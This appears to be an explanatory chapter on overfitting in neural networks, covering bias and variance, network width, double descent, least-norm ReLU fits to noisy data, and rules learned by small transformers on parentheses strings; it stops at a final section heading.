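Most of the regression networks described so far learned from labels with little or no noise and made errors where they had no examples. With noisy labels, a network can also make errors close to its examples, because its curve can bend towards each label instead of following the underlying pattern. Extra hidden units allow more of these bends, so a common rule was to use fewer parameters than examples. Experiments with small networks have since shown that the number of hidden units is a poor predictor of how much noise a network fits.

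### Bias and variance

The reasoning behind the rule comes from statistics, and Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, applied it to neural networks. Imagine collecting many training sets from the same source and training one network on each. At a given input, let g be the true value, f the output of one of these networks and m the average output of all of them. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

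average of (f − g)² = (m − g)² + average of (f − m)²

This follows from writing f − g as (f − m) + (m − g) and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because f − m does. The difference m − g is the bias, an error that remains however many networks we average. The average of (f − m)² is the variance, which measures how much the output changes from one training set to another.

A very simple estimator shows how the two trade off. Suppose the true curve is sin(x/3), with one example at every whole number and noise spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. The variance of this noise is 0.0208. To estimate the curve at x = 5, we can take the label there or average it with its neighbours on both sides:

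| Labels averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0069 | 0.0083 |
| 9 | 0.1092 | 0.0023 | 0.1115 |

Averaging three labels cuts the variance to a third and adds little bias. Averaging nine reduces the variance further but flattens the top of the wave.

A narrow network also smooths the data, because its curve can't bend often enough to follow every label. Geman and colleagues therefore expected extra hidden units to lower the bias and raise the variance. They trained networks to tell whether a point lies above or below a wavy line, repeating the experiment with 100 training sets of 100 examples each. When a point's position fully determined its label, the widest network, with 15 hidden units, had the lowest error. When they made the labels near the line partly random, a network with one hidden unit did best. With five hidden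 units on this second task, variance contributed about 0.13 to the squared error and bias 0.05.

When Geman and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, bias fell and variance generally rose with width, but variance dipped again in the widest networks, which had up to 24 hidden units. They suspected that incomplete training caused the dip, partly because they had stopped training early on purpose.

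### Twenty-one points on a sine curve

Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000), in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, fitted networks to the same kind of data as in the averaging example, with 21 inputs from 0 to 20. Over this range, sin(x/3) rises to 1, falls to −1 and begins to rise again. Each network had one hidden layer and was trained for 100,000 gradient descent steps, with a step size that shrank steadily from 0.5 to zero. The researchers also fitted polynomials to the same points for comparison.

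| Model | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 1 hidden unit | 4 | Too simple |
| Network with 2 hidden units | 7 | Good fit |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 31 | Good fit |
| Network with 50 hidden units | 151 | Good fit |
| Polynomial of order 2 | 3 | Too simple |
| Polynomial of order 10 | 11 | Good fit |
| Polynomial of order 20 | 21 | Close to the labels, poor between them |

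A single S-shaped unit, the usual kind at the time, only rises or only falls, so it cannot follow the wave. Two units can follow it if one rises gradually across the whole range and the other falls more steeply in the middle, because their sum then rises, falls and rises again.

The polynomial of order 20 has 21 coefficients, as many as there are examples, so exactly one such polynomial passes through all 21 labels. Its value at any x is a weighted sum of the labels. At x = 0.5, near the left end, the label at x = 10 has a weight of about 1,200. Noise of 0.1 in that label moves the polynomial by about 120 at x = 0.5, where the true curve is at 0.17.

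The network with 50 hidden units has seven times as many parameters as examples, and it too could pass through every label, but its curve stayed smooth. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent, which starts from small weights and can make them large only after many steps. A unit with a small input weight has a nearly straight output across the data, so the network represents smooth functions before it reaches any that could follow the noise.

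The evidence for this case is a set of plots for a single dataset, without test errors. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1997) had reported the same experiment earlier in *Lessons in Neural Network Training*, along with a case that had the opposite result. In that case, a network with only three hidden units overfitted six points. It had 1.7 parameters per example, while the 50-unit network that fitted 21 points well had 7.2, so the ratio of parameters to examples cannot explain the difference. Six points may have been too few to show which bends were noise.

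### A curve with a slow half and a fast half

The second test curve of Caruana and colleagues oscillates three times as fast in its right half as in its left. From 0 to π it is −cos(x), with five noisy examples, and from π to 2π it is cos(3(x − π)), with 15 examples. A polynomial of order 6 fitted the left half well but could not bend enough to fit the right. One of order 10 fitted the right half better but also fitted the noise on the left, and no order fitted both halves well.

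Networks with 10 and 100 hidden units fitted both halves without visible overfitting. Every coefficient of a polynomial affects the whole curve, but a hidden unit can bend the function in one place and leave it nearly straight elsewhere. A wide network can therefore use many units on the right without fitting the noise on the left.

It did so only with ordinary gradient descent, though. The researchers also trained networks by conjugate gradient, a faster method that uses earlier steps to choose the direction of the next one. This gave a lower training error but a worse fit to the true curve. Across ten runs at each of several widths from 5 to 50, large networks did better with gradient descent, and even the best width for conjugate gradient was prone to overfitting. Networks trained by conjugate gradient that were wide enough for the fast half often followed the noise in the slow half, and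 their weights were typically larger. Both methods used the same data and architecture, so the difference came from training alone.

### Stopping before the noise

To test whether these results held on harder problems, Caruana and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 800 hidden units on seven tasks, including pronouncing English text, controlling a simulated robot arm, modelling sonar readings and steering a vehicle from camera images. The training sets had only 100 to 1,000 examples, while the networks had roughly 500 to 100,000 parameters.

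On four of the seven tasks, the largest networks did no worse than smaller ones. On the other three they did worse, but by so little that the researchers needed many runs to establish the difference statistically. A network that was slightly too small usually performed worse than one that was far too large.

These comparisons relied on early stopping, which means tracking the error on held-out examples during training and keeping the version of the network with the lowest error. The training error usually keeps falling after that point, but mostly because the network is fitting noise. Narrow networks need early stopping too. On the pronunciation task, some of the small networks became much worse when trained for too long. Geman and colleagues had found the same on their digits with only four hidden units, where the total error was lowest after about 100 steps and then increased.

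To see why a network with 800 hidden units does so little harm, Caruana and colleagues compared it with smaller networks as it trained. They trained networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units on the pronunciation task and saved the best version of each. Then they trained the 800-unit network and repeatedly measured the squared difference between its outputs and those of each saved network. It came closest first to the 10-unit network, then to the 25-unit one, then to the 50-unit one and so on. A large network thus passes through functions similar to those of smaller networks during training, and early stopping can end training near the best of them.

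The large network did not match the saved ones exactly, but the networks were much closer to one another than to the correct answers. The squared differences between the large network and the saved ones were about 200 to 400, compared with an error of about 1,600 against the correct answers.

Large networks may also do well because they are easier to train. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, used a random network with ten hidden units to generate noiseless labels, then trained networks with 10 to 50 hidden units on them. Each could in principle match the original network exactly, but none reached zero training error. With 2,000 examples, networks with 40 units had the lowest average error on both the training and the test data. The researchers caution that this advantage should disappear if one trained the ten-unit network enough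 times to find a near-perfect solution.

### Number of pieces and where they go

For a ReLU network with one input, we can calculate how much additional units could improve the fit if training placed their breakpoints perfectly. Suppose a straight piece joins two points on a smooth curve f, at x = a and x = b, and let h = b − a be its width. Let e(x) be the curve minus the piece, which is zero at both ends. Its second derivative equals f″, because a straight line has a second derivative of zero.

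If f″ is never larger than M in size, we can compare e with the arch q(x) = M(x − a)(b − x)/2, which is also zero at both ends and has second derivative −M. The second derivative of q − e is −M − f″, which is never positive. So q − e curves downwards everywhere, and because it is zero at both ends, it cannot be negative in between. The same argument works for q + e. The error is therefore never larger than q, which peaks at the midpoint with the value

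M·h²/8

For x², the second derivative is 2 everywhere, and the piece lies above the curve by (x − a)(b − x). The largest error is h²/4, which equals the bound with M = 2. A piece that joins points on the curve can be improved by lowering it by half its largest error. It then misses equally far above and below the curve, which halves the largest error to h²/8, or M·h²/16. No straight piece of the same width can do better on a parabola.

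Twelve hidden units allow at most 13 pieces. If these divide the range from −3 to 3 equally, each is 0.46 wide. The largest error is 0.053 if the pieces join points on the parabola and 0.027 if they are placed to minimize it. Doubling the number of pieces divides both errors by four.

This only describes capacity, that is, what the network could do. The experiment by Rocha and colleagues with 12 hidden units on x², mentioned earlier, separates capacity from placement by keeping the width fixed and adding data. They counted a breakpoint as usable if the slope changed there by more than 0.05:

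| Evenly spaced examples | Usable breakpoints | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.399 |
| 10 | 10 | |
| 25 | 11 | |
| 150 | 12 | 0.052 |

Five examples between −3 and 3 are 1.5 apart, so straight lines between neighbours would miss the parabola by up to 1.5²/4 = 0.56. The network already had ten usable breakpoints, but five examples were too few to determine where to put them. If 0.052 is the largest error, the network with 150 examples did about as well as 13 straight lines of equal horizontal width joining points on the curve.

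Training often does worse than that. Rocha and colleagues also trained networks of eight widths on a parabola, with three random starts each. Each network's largest error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times the minimum possible with the number of pieces it used. One network with ten units, trained between −1 and 4, missed by up to 0.270, although 11 equal pieces could have kept the error below 0.026.

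With noisy labels, placing breakpoints more accurately isn't always desirable, because they can also end up where they fit the noise in individual labels. Twenty ReLU units can fit the 21 points on the sine curve exactly, just as three could fit four points. By the bias and variance argument, test error should keep rising as a network approaches 20 units and stay high beyond that.

### The second descent

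Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that test error often falls twice as the number of hidden units grows. The error first follows the textbook U-shape, falling and then rising. It peaks near the width at which the network can first fit the training data exactly, then falls again, often to below the bottom of the U. They called this double descent. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) traces the effect in simple linear models back to work from 1995.

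The steps are easiest to follow if the hidden units stay at their random starting values and training chooses only the output weights, by least squares. Suppose there are n examples and N hidden units:

1. When N is much smaller than n, the network cannot match every label, so the fit averages out much of the noise. More units reduce the bias at first, but the variance grows as N approaches n.
2. When N equals n, there are as many output weights as labels to match, and usually exactly one solution. The network has to reproduce all the noise, however large the weights this requires.
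3. When N is larger than n, infinitely many solutions fit exactly. Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest weight norm. An additional unit cannot increase this minimum, because the previous solution is still available with a weight of zero on the new unit.

In an example with one input, networks with 40 and 4,000 random ReLU units both fitted the same ten points exactly. The weight norm, scaled for width, was 695 in the narrower network and 159 in the wider one, and the wider network's curve was visibly smoother.

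The peak can be severe. A network with random wave-shaped units, trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, was useless as a classifier when it had 10,000 units. With enough additional units, it became more accurate than the best network with fewer than 10,000.

Belkin and colleagues saw a similar curve in ReLU networks with random hidden units and in networks with one hidden layer in which they trained all the weights. In one experiment, they trained networks of the second kind on 4,000 digit images of 784 pixels each, with one output for each of the ten digits. Such a network with H hidden units has 785H + 10(H + 1) = 795H + 10 parameters, and it has to match 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 output values. The peak appeared at about 50 hidden units, where the number of parameters equals the number of output values.

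The choice of starting weights could have affected this result. Below the expected peak, each network started from the trained weights of a smaller one, while those above it started from random weights, so the method changed exactly where the researchers expected the curve to turn. When they repeated the experiment with random starts at every width, the results varied more between runs, but the double descent was still recognisable.

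Because the peak is narrow, experiments that try only a few widths can miss it. A network with H hidden units has 3H + 1 parameters when fitted to the 21-point sine, so the number of parameters passes the number of points between six and seven units. Caruana and colleagues show networks with 2 and 10 units but nothing in between. They might not have found a peak even if they had tried seven, since gradient descent had not fit the noise even with 50 units.

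### Why noise raises the peak

A network with two fixed hidden units and two training examples shows how a little label noise can greatly change a prediction. Unit A outputs 1 at both examples, while unit B outputs 1 at the first and 1.1 at the second. If both labels are 1, the only exact fit has a weight of 1 on A and 0 on B. If noise raises the second label to 1.1, the only exact fit swaps these weights. At a new input where A outputs 1 and B outputs 3, the prediction then changes from 1 to 3. Noise of 0.1 changes the prediction by 2 because the units' outputs are nearly identical at the examples, so fitting even slightly different labels requires a large change in the weights.

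Adding unit C, which outputs 0 at the first example and 1 at the second, gives the network more weights than labels. The exact fit with the smallest weight norm accounts for nearly all the noise by changing the weight on C by about 0.1, while the weights on A and B change by only 0.005 each. If C outputs 2 at the new input, the prediction there moves by 0.21 instead of 2.

Linear regression makes the same effect precise, and *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it as one of the cleanest solvable examples of double descent. Suppose the N features are independent, normally distributed and of variance 1, and the noise in the labels has variance σ². The part of the average squared test error that comes from noise is

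- σ²·N/(n − N − 1) when N is less than n − 1
- σ²·n/(N − n − 1) when N is greater than n + 1

For 21 examples this gives:

| Features N | Error from noise |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11σ² |
| 10 | 1.00σ² |
| 19 | 19σ² |
| 23 | 21σ² |
| 50 | 0.75σ² |
| 232 | 0.10σ² |

The fits with 23, 50 and 232 features all reproduce the noisy labels exactly, but the error caused by noise differs by a factor of 210. Doubling the typical size of the noise quadruples every entry, which adds much more error near the peak than far from it.

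The rest of the error depends on the true function and does not vanish when the labels are noise-free, as *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (2026) notes in its review of earlier theory. Whether the total error falls again after the peak therefore depends on how strong the true pattern is relative to the noise. A peak can also occur without noise. Belkin and colleagues found one at 256 features in a model with one input and 256 examples, both with and without noise. The parts of the target that the available features cannot represent act like noise, because an exact fit has to reproduce them with the wrong features.

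Experiments with trained networks support the role of noise. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) summarises earlier work in which the peak grew with the share of wrong labels. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 photographs after randomising 20% of the labels. Individual networks showed the peak, but averaging the predictions of eight training runs reduced it. This would be expected if much of the peak is variance, because averaging cancels differences between networks but not the errors they share. But the averaged runs also used a different training method, which added random disturbances at each step, so averaging may not explain the whole reduction.

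The peak does not always appear. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer and between 2 and 10,000 units on handwritten digits. The test error kept falling after the training error reached zero, as in double descent, but there was no peak. Clean labels alone are unlikely to explain this, because Belkin and colleagues found a peak on digits without adding noise. The widths were spread over several orders of magnitude, so the experiment may have missed a narrow peak.

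### Same width, different amounts of noise

If the peak comes from large weights that an exact fit requires, a penalty on large weights should remove it. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) tested this with random ReLU units on 512 examples, 20% of which had wrong labels. It used widths from 16 to 4,096 units, with 40 training sets for each width. Without a penalty, the test error peaked at about 512 units. A small penalty on the squared output weights, which has the same effect as weight decay, removed the peak. The penalty prevents an exact fit wherever matching the remaining noise would require very large weights.

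Stopping early has a similar effect. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) studied networks whose units square their input. In simulations, the error was lowest partway through training and higher by the end, even without noise, and noisy labels increased the difference. Belkin and colleagues suggest that double descent went unnoticed for so long partly because practitioners usually stop training when the test error stops improving, which hides the peak.

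To tell whether a network has fitted the noise, one therefore needs to know its width, how it was trained, when training stopped and how large its weights became. For random features and linear regression, theory can predict the whole error curve from such information. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, reports that there is still no complete theory for deep nonlinear networks.

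### More units and the tail

All these improvements apply to inputs within the range of the examples. A network with a thousand hidden ReLU units could in principle match x² to within 0.000005 between −3 and 3, but its output would continue in a straight line outside that range and still miss the parabola by about 49 at x = 10.

With noisy labels, extra units can make the tail worse. Suppose a ReLU network fits the 21 points of sin(x/3), and its last piece passes exactly through the final two labels. The noise in each label has a standard deviation of 0.144, so the noise in the slope has a standard deviation of 0.144 × √2 = 0.20. The true slope at x = 20 is only 0.31. Ten units past the last example, a slope error of 0.20 shifts the output by 2, which is the full height of the wave. If a narrower network fitted one straight piece to the last five labels instead, the standard deviation of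 the noise in the slope would be 0.05, although the piece would be slightly biased because the curve bends between x = 16 and x = 20.

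## Thirty noisy points and unlimited width

A wide network can fit noisy labels exactly in infinitely many ways, and double descent depends on training finding a fit with small weights. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) studies the extreme case, in which a network with one input and unlimited ReLU units fits the labels exactly with the smallest possible weight norm.

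Their illustration has 30 examples at random inputs between 0 and 1. The true function is zero everywhere, so the labels, drawn from a standard normal distribution, are pure noise. The fitted curve passes through all 30 points, and in some gaps it forms spikes that extend above or below the data. How much harm the spikes do depends on how one measures the error and how the inputs are spaced.

### Why the least norm

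Least norm is a natural rule for choosing among the exact fits because, as the weight decay penalty shrinks towards zero, the best penalised fit approaches an exact fit with the least norm. Gradient descent without a penalty also tends towards small weights in some settings, but Joshi and colleagues call this tendency "not well understood" for regression with ReLU networks. They treat least norm as a starting point for studying trained networks.

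Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, prove that the least-norm fit to n examples has at most n − 1 corners, the places where the fitted line changes slope. For 30 examples that is at most 29, even in a network with a million units. Any further units change slope at the same places as others or do nothing.

### A price on changes of slope

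A hidden unit with input weight w and output weight a changes the slope by |aw| at its breakpoint. Many pairs of weights give the same change but have different norms. For a change of 4, the weights a = 1 and w = 4 give (a² + w²)/2 = 8.5, while a = 2 and w = 2 give 4. For any given change, this quantity is smallest when the two weights have equal size, and it then equals the change of slope.

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved that this holds for the whole function. If the weight norm doesn't count the constants bᵢ, half its smallest possible value equals the sum of all changes of slope, counted as positive numbers. Functions that are very steep compared with how much they bend are an exception, unless the network has a skip connection, which adds a straight line a₀x + b₀ to the output without adding to the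 norm. Joshi and colleagues include one for this reason. Ongie, Soudry and Srebro (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the result to several inputs, where the formula for the smallest norm is more complicated.

Boursier and Flammarion add the constants to the norm. A corner at x = p that changes the slope by d then costs

|d|·√(1 + p²)

The extra factor looks harmless, but it decides which exact fit wins.

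### One spike, worked by hand

The obvious way to fit noisy points exactly is to join them with straight lines. Between two neighbouring examples, the output stays between their labels. If the true function is zero and the noise has variance σ², the average squared error in every gap is two thirds of σ², whatever the gap's length. Savarese and colleagues showed that this is also one of the least-norm fits when the norm leaves out the bias terms.

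Now take four examples, written as (input, label):

(0.500, 1), (0.501, 0), (0.521, 0), (0.522, 1)

The first two are very close together, so the line through them has a slope of −1,000. The line through the last two has a slope of +1,000. Every exact fit has to get from the one slope to the other, so the changes of slope add up to at least 2,000. Joining the dots makes two changes of 1,000, one at each end of the middle gap. But the network can also extend both steep lines into the gap until they meet:

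−1,000·(x − 0.501) = 1,000·(x − 0.521)

The two lines meet at x = 0.511, where both have reached −10. This fit has a single corner, where the slope changes by 2,000. The table includes a third fit, which follows each steep line halfway down and is flat in between.

| Fit | Corners at | Output at 0.511 | Cost, constants free | Cost, constants penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the dots | 0.501 and 0.521 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,246.06 |
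| Halfway | 0.506 and 0.516 | −5 | 2,000 | 2,246.01 |
| Spike | 0.511 | −10 | 2,000 | 2,245.99 |

The three fits have the same penalty when the constants are not penalised. If the constants are penalised too, the spike has the smallest penalty, and the network outputs −10 at an input whose neighbours all have labels of 0 or 1.

One corner beats two because of the triangle inequality. Think of each corner as an arrow that goes d to the right and d·p upwards, so that its length, |d|·√(1 + p²), is its cost. To the right of two corners, their combined contribution is

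d₁(x − p₁) + d₂(x − p₂) = (d₁ + d₂)x − (d₁p₁ + d₂p₂)

which depends only on the sum of the two arrows. A single corner with that sum as its arrow therefore gives the same function outside the stretch between p₁ and p₂. Its arrow runs directly from start to finish while the other two make a detour, so it is shorter. The swap keeps the fit exact as long as both corners bend the same way and no example lies between them.

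The saving here is only 0.07 out of 2,246, or about 0.003%, so it does very little to push training toward the full spike rather than the fits in between.

### Which gaps get a spike

*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) gives a geometric rule for all least-norm fits with free constants. The rule starts from the line that joins neighbouring examples with straight segments, and depends on whether that line bends upwards or downwards at each example. If it bends in opposite directions at two neighbouring examples, the fit between them is the straight segment. If it bends upwards at both, the fit can sag below the segment, but no further than the extended segments from the two neighbouring gaps. If it bends downwards at both, the fit can bulge above the segment, up to the same extended segments.

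The fit with penalised constants also follows this rule, but each dataset has only one such fit. Joshi and colleagues show that this fit reaches the tip when exactly two examples in a row bend the same way and the examples around them do not.

For labels of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the depth of the spike is the length of the middle gap divided by the total length of the gaps on either side. In the worked example this is 0.020/0.002 = 10. Deep spikes therefore occur only when there are two pairs of examples, the examples in each pair nearly coincide but have different labels, and the gap between the pairs is longer.

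### Average error and squared error

Joshi and colleagues prove that the average absolute error of the least-norm fit stays within a constant factor of the noise as the number of examples grows. More data don't remove the error or make it much worse. This is called tempered overfitting, a term from a classification that Mallinar and colleagues proposed in 2022. The average squared error of the same fit grows without bound, so the overfitting is catastrophic by that measure.

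The two results can both be true because squaring gives much more weight to a few deep spikes. If the inputs range from 0 to 1, the gap in the worked example takes up 2% of that range. The spike adds 0.1 to the average absolute output but 0.67 to the average squared output.

Larger training sets also contain more extreme gaps. The gaps between random inputs behave like independent exponential variables, rescaled to fill the range, so the probability that a gap is more than h times as long as its two neighbours combined is about 1/(1 + h)². That is 25% for h = 1, 0.83% for h = 10 and 0.0098% for h = 100. About one in five datasets of 30 examples contains a gap as extreme as the one in the worked example, and even then the labels will not always produce a spike.

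A spike that is ten times as deep is thus about a hundred times as rare. In the average absolute error, the extra depth only partly offsets the rarity, so deeper spikes contribute less and the total stays finite. In the average squared error, a spike ten times as deep counts a hundred times as much, which cancels the rarity. Spikes between 10 and 100 deep then contribute about as much as spikes between 100 and 1,000 deep, and so on without end. Deeper spikes appear as the dataset grows, so the average squared error keeps growing too, but slowly, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in data. "Catastrophic" describes what happens in the limit of unlimited data, and a few hundred examples need not produce a disaster.

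Evenly spaced inputs remove the problem. With equal gaps, the labels 1, 0, 0 and 1 produce a dip to −0.5 instead of −10, because the lines are less steep. Joshi and colleagues prove that even spacing also keeps the average squared error within a constant factor of the noise. The unlimited growth therefore needs both noisy labels and uneven spacing. Theorists often assume even spacing to simplify a proof, which may remove the behaviour they want to study.

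The result for absolute error holds for nearly every training set, but the average error over all training sets is infinite. This is because the least-norm fit continues the line through the two outermost examples at each end of the data, and that line can be almost vertical if the two examples are very close together. In the picture with 30 points, an outermost gap of average length gives this line a slope with a standard deviation of about 44. The output would typically be off by more than 4 at a tenth of the range past the last example, although the true function is zero.

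### When the labels contain no noise

The same fits do well on noiseless labels. Suppose the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then no line joining two neighbouring examples is steeper than L. Hanin proves that a least-norm fit is never steeper than the steepest of these lines. With m evenly spaced examples between 0 and 1, every input is within 1/m of an example. The fit and the true function agree at that example and each change by at most L/m between it and the input, so they differ by at most 2L/m. For L = 1 and 100 examples, this bound is 0.02.

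No method that uses only L and the labels can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. For random inputs the bound is larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of m, because some gaps between inputs are longer.

In the worked example, noiseless labels from a function with L = 1 would differ by at most 0.001 across each of the two narrow gaps. The extended lines would have slopes of at most 1, and the spike would be at most 0.01 deep. The network extends lines into the gap with or without noise, but noise makes the lines steep.

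### Classification ignores the height of a spike

A two-class classifier uses only the sign of its output, so it doesn't matter how far a spike extends on the correct side of zero. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a simple task in which the correct class is always +1 but each training label is flipped to −1 with probability p. They measured the share of new inputs the network misclassifies.

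With one input, this share grows in proportion to p for any exact fit whose norm can't be reduced by a small adjustment. The overfitting is tempered, and once the network is wide enough to fit the labels, extra width makes no difference.

A later paper, *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), shows why. It fully describes least-norm classifiers with one input, under a mild assumption about the data. Wherever the label changes between two neighbouring examples, the output runs in a straight line between −1 and 1, so it crosses zero halfway. Between neighbouring examples of the same class, the output stays at least 1 away from zero. Inside the training region, each input therefore gets the label of its nearest training example. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the classifier is wrong on about 10% of new inputs.

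Kornowski and colleagues prove that when the number of inputs is well above the square of the number of examples, the error rate falls towards zero even though the network still fits every flipped label. This is called benign overfitting. Random examples in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the network can use its constants to output +1 almost everywhere and correct each flipped example separately. Without constants, a network with two hidden units has an error rate of at least one half as soon as it fits a single flipped label.

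Their experiments covered the range in between and used stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from part of the data. With 500 or 2,000 examples, the errors shifted gradually from tempered to benign as the number of inputs rose. Changing the width from 50 to 3,000 units hardly affected the results.

### How close gradient descent comes

For regression, no theorem guarantees that ordinary training reaches the least-norm fit. Hanin considers it "plausible but by no means obvious" that training reaches this fit when weight decay fades to zero. Savarese and colleagues used very small weight decay to train networks with 20 and 100 units on ten points. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost of 4.35 but computed different functions, as the ties in the table suggest.

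Boursier and Flammarion trained networks of 200 units with a stronger penalty. When the penalty included the constants, the fit had two corners, the fewest that could match the data. When it left them out, the breakpoints were scattered and the curve was almost smooth in places. With smaller starting weights, both versions produced few corners. Boursier and Flammarion also cite proofs by others that gradient descent in some cases favors the fit with the fewest corners over the one with the least norm. The two fits are the same on many datasets, which may be why researchers expected gradient descent to find the least-norm fit in general. Joshi and colleagues note that Shevchenko and colleagues had observed the spikes in networks trained by gradient descent.

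More has been proved about classification. Kornowski and colleagues explain that gradient descent with very small steps on a standard classification loss moves towards a KKT point of the least-norm problem once the network classifies every training example correctly. At such a point the weights meet the first-order conditions for a minimum, but a solution with a smaller norm may exist elsewhere. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) overstates the same theorems by describing them as convergence to a least-norm fit.

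In a case from Drabik and colleagues with four training examples, (−2, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), the lowest cost is 6, but a network without a skip connection also has KKT points with costs of 7 and 11. They prove that with a skip connection, every KKT point has the lowest cost. However, the convergence theorems don't cover networks with a skip connection, so this doesn't guarantee that training reaches the lowest cost. If a network with a skip connection is trained with a small weight decay, any point where training comes to rest with every example on the correct side is a true minimum of the penalised loss.

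### Other ways to fit noise exactly

Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, examined whether the harm comes from fitting noise or from the rule that selects the fit. They designed starting weights for which exact fits become harmless. Most hidden units start out active only on a tiny patch of the input space, and the others learn the overall pattern. Gradient descent then fits the noise with spikes so narrow that a new input almost never lands on one. As the data grow, the error approaches the best possible value. The theorem covers inputs on a circle or a higher-dimensional sphere, and the required training time grows roughly with the cube of the number of examples.

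Such narrow spikes require large weights or steep slopes, so a preference for small norms works against them. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema et al., 2026) proves a related limit for smooth functions in general. It uses a norm that measures the size of a function and its derivatives. If a function fits the data exactly and its norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible for such a fit, its error stays above a fixed level however many examples there are. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label must stay near it for some distance, and these neighbourhoods together keep covering a fixed share of the inputs. The theorem is about functions, not network weights, and it holds only for a limited range of smoothness.

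Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, remove the preference altogether. They consider a network drawn at random from all settings of bounded weights that fit the data. If a much smaller network can represent the true function, the drawn network usually predicts well, because a large network can contain a copy of the small one in very many ways. When a share ε of the labels is wrong, the proportion of inputs with a noticeable error is at most about W·ε, where W is the width. This bound is of little use for very wide networks, since W·ε soon exceeds 1 as W grows. It also limits only how often the output is wrong, not by how much, so a spike to −10 would count the same as one to −0.5.

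## 270 models with the same accuracy and different rules

The theory of least-norm fits covers networks with one hidden layer. For other networks, one can train the network and look inside it for signs of what it will do on new inputs. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* with small transformers that classify strings of parentheses.

In a larger follow-up, the group trained 270 of these models. All were almost perfectly accurate on familiar strings but followed different rules on new ones. Certain internal patterns, measured only on familiar strings, often predicted which rule a model would follow. However, disabling these patterns sometimes strengthened the predicted behaviour.

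### Two rules that fit the same strings

The models output True or False for each string. Two rules are natural candidates, and both depend on the depth at each position, which is the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones.

- The counting rule answers True if the depth at the end is zero.
- The nesting rule answers True if the depth at the end is zero and is never negative on the way.

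A position with negative depth is a violation, because more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. The table also includes a third rule, which returns True whenever the first symbol is an opening parenthesis.

| String | Depths | Counting | Nesting | First symbol | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | True | Training |
| `((()` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | False | False | True | Training |
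| `)())` | −1, 0, −1, −2 | False | False | False | Training |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | True | Test |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | True | False | False | Test |

In the training data, every True string satisfies both rules and every False string satisfies neither. Counting and nesting therefore both fit the data, just as the sine and its polynomial both fit the examples between −π and π. The test strings all have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are wrongly nested, so every one is True under the counting rule and False under the nesting rule.

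The researchers scored each model by the share of test strings it rejected. A model that checks nesting scores 100%, and one that only counts symbols scores 0%. The first-symbol rule scores about 55%. Among all strings of length n with equal numbers of the two symbols, half begin with a closing parenthesis. Removing the correctly nested strings, which all begin with an opening parenthesis, raises this share to 1/2 + 1/n. For n = 20, close to the average length in the experiment, that is 55%.

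### How attention combines symbols

A transformer represents each symbol in a string as a vector (a list of numbers). Its attention heads move information between positions. For a given position, a head computes a score for that position and each earlier one, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. If three positions have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the head is said to attend mostly to the first.

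Each layer of a transformer has one or more heads, followed by a small one-hidden-layer network that processes each position separately. In the parentheses task, the model outputs its answer at a marker after the last symbol, so the weights at this marker show which symbols feed most directly into the answer.

An attention head can be useful even if it gives equal weight to every position. If an opening parenthesis counts as +1 and a closing one as −1, the head's output is the final depth divided by the length of the string, which is zero exactly when the string has equal numbers of each. One layer is therefore enough for the counting rule.

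Two layers with equal weights are enough to check nesting. For `())(`, the first layer computes the running averages 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. A ReLU unit with an input weight of −1 turns these into 0, 0, 1/3 and 0. The second layer averages them to 1/12. This average is positive whenever the string contains a violation. A single layer has no earlier layer to supply the depths, which probably explains much of the difference between shallow and deep models in the experiment.

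Equal attention weights can solve the task, so a model's attention need not resemble the method a person would use. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) found widely varying attention patterns in transformers trained on the same parentheses data. Most of these patterns did not look like a stack, the running list of unclosed parentheses a programmer would keep.

### What the 270 runs learned

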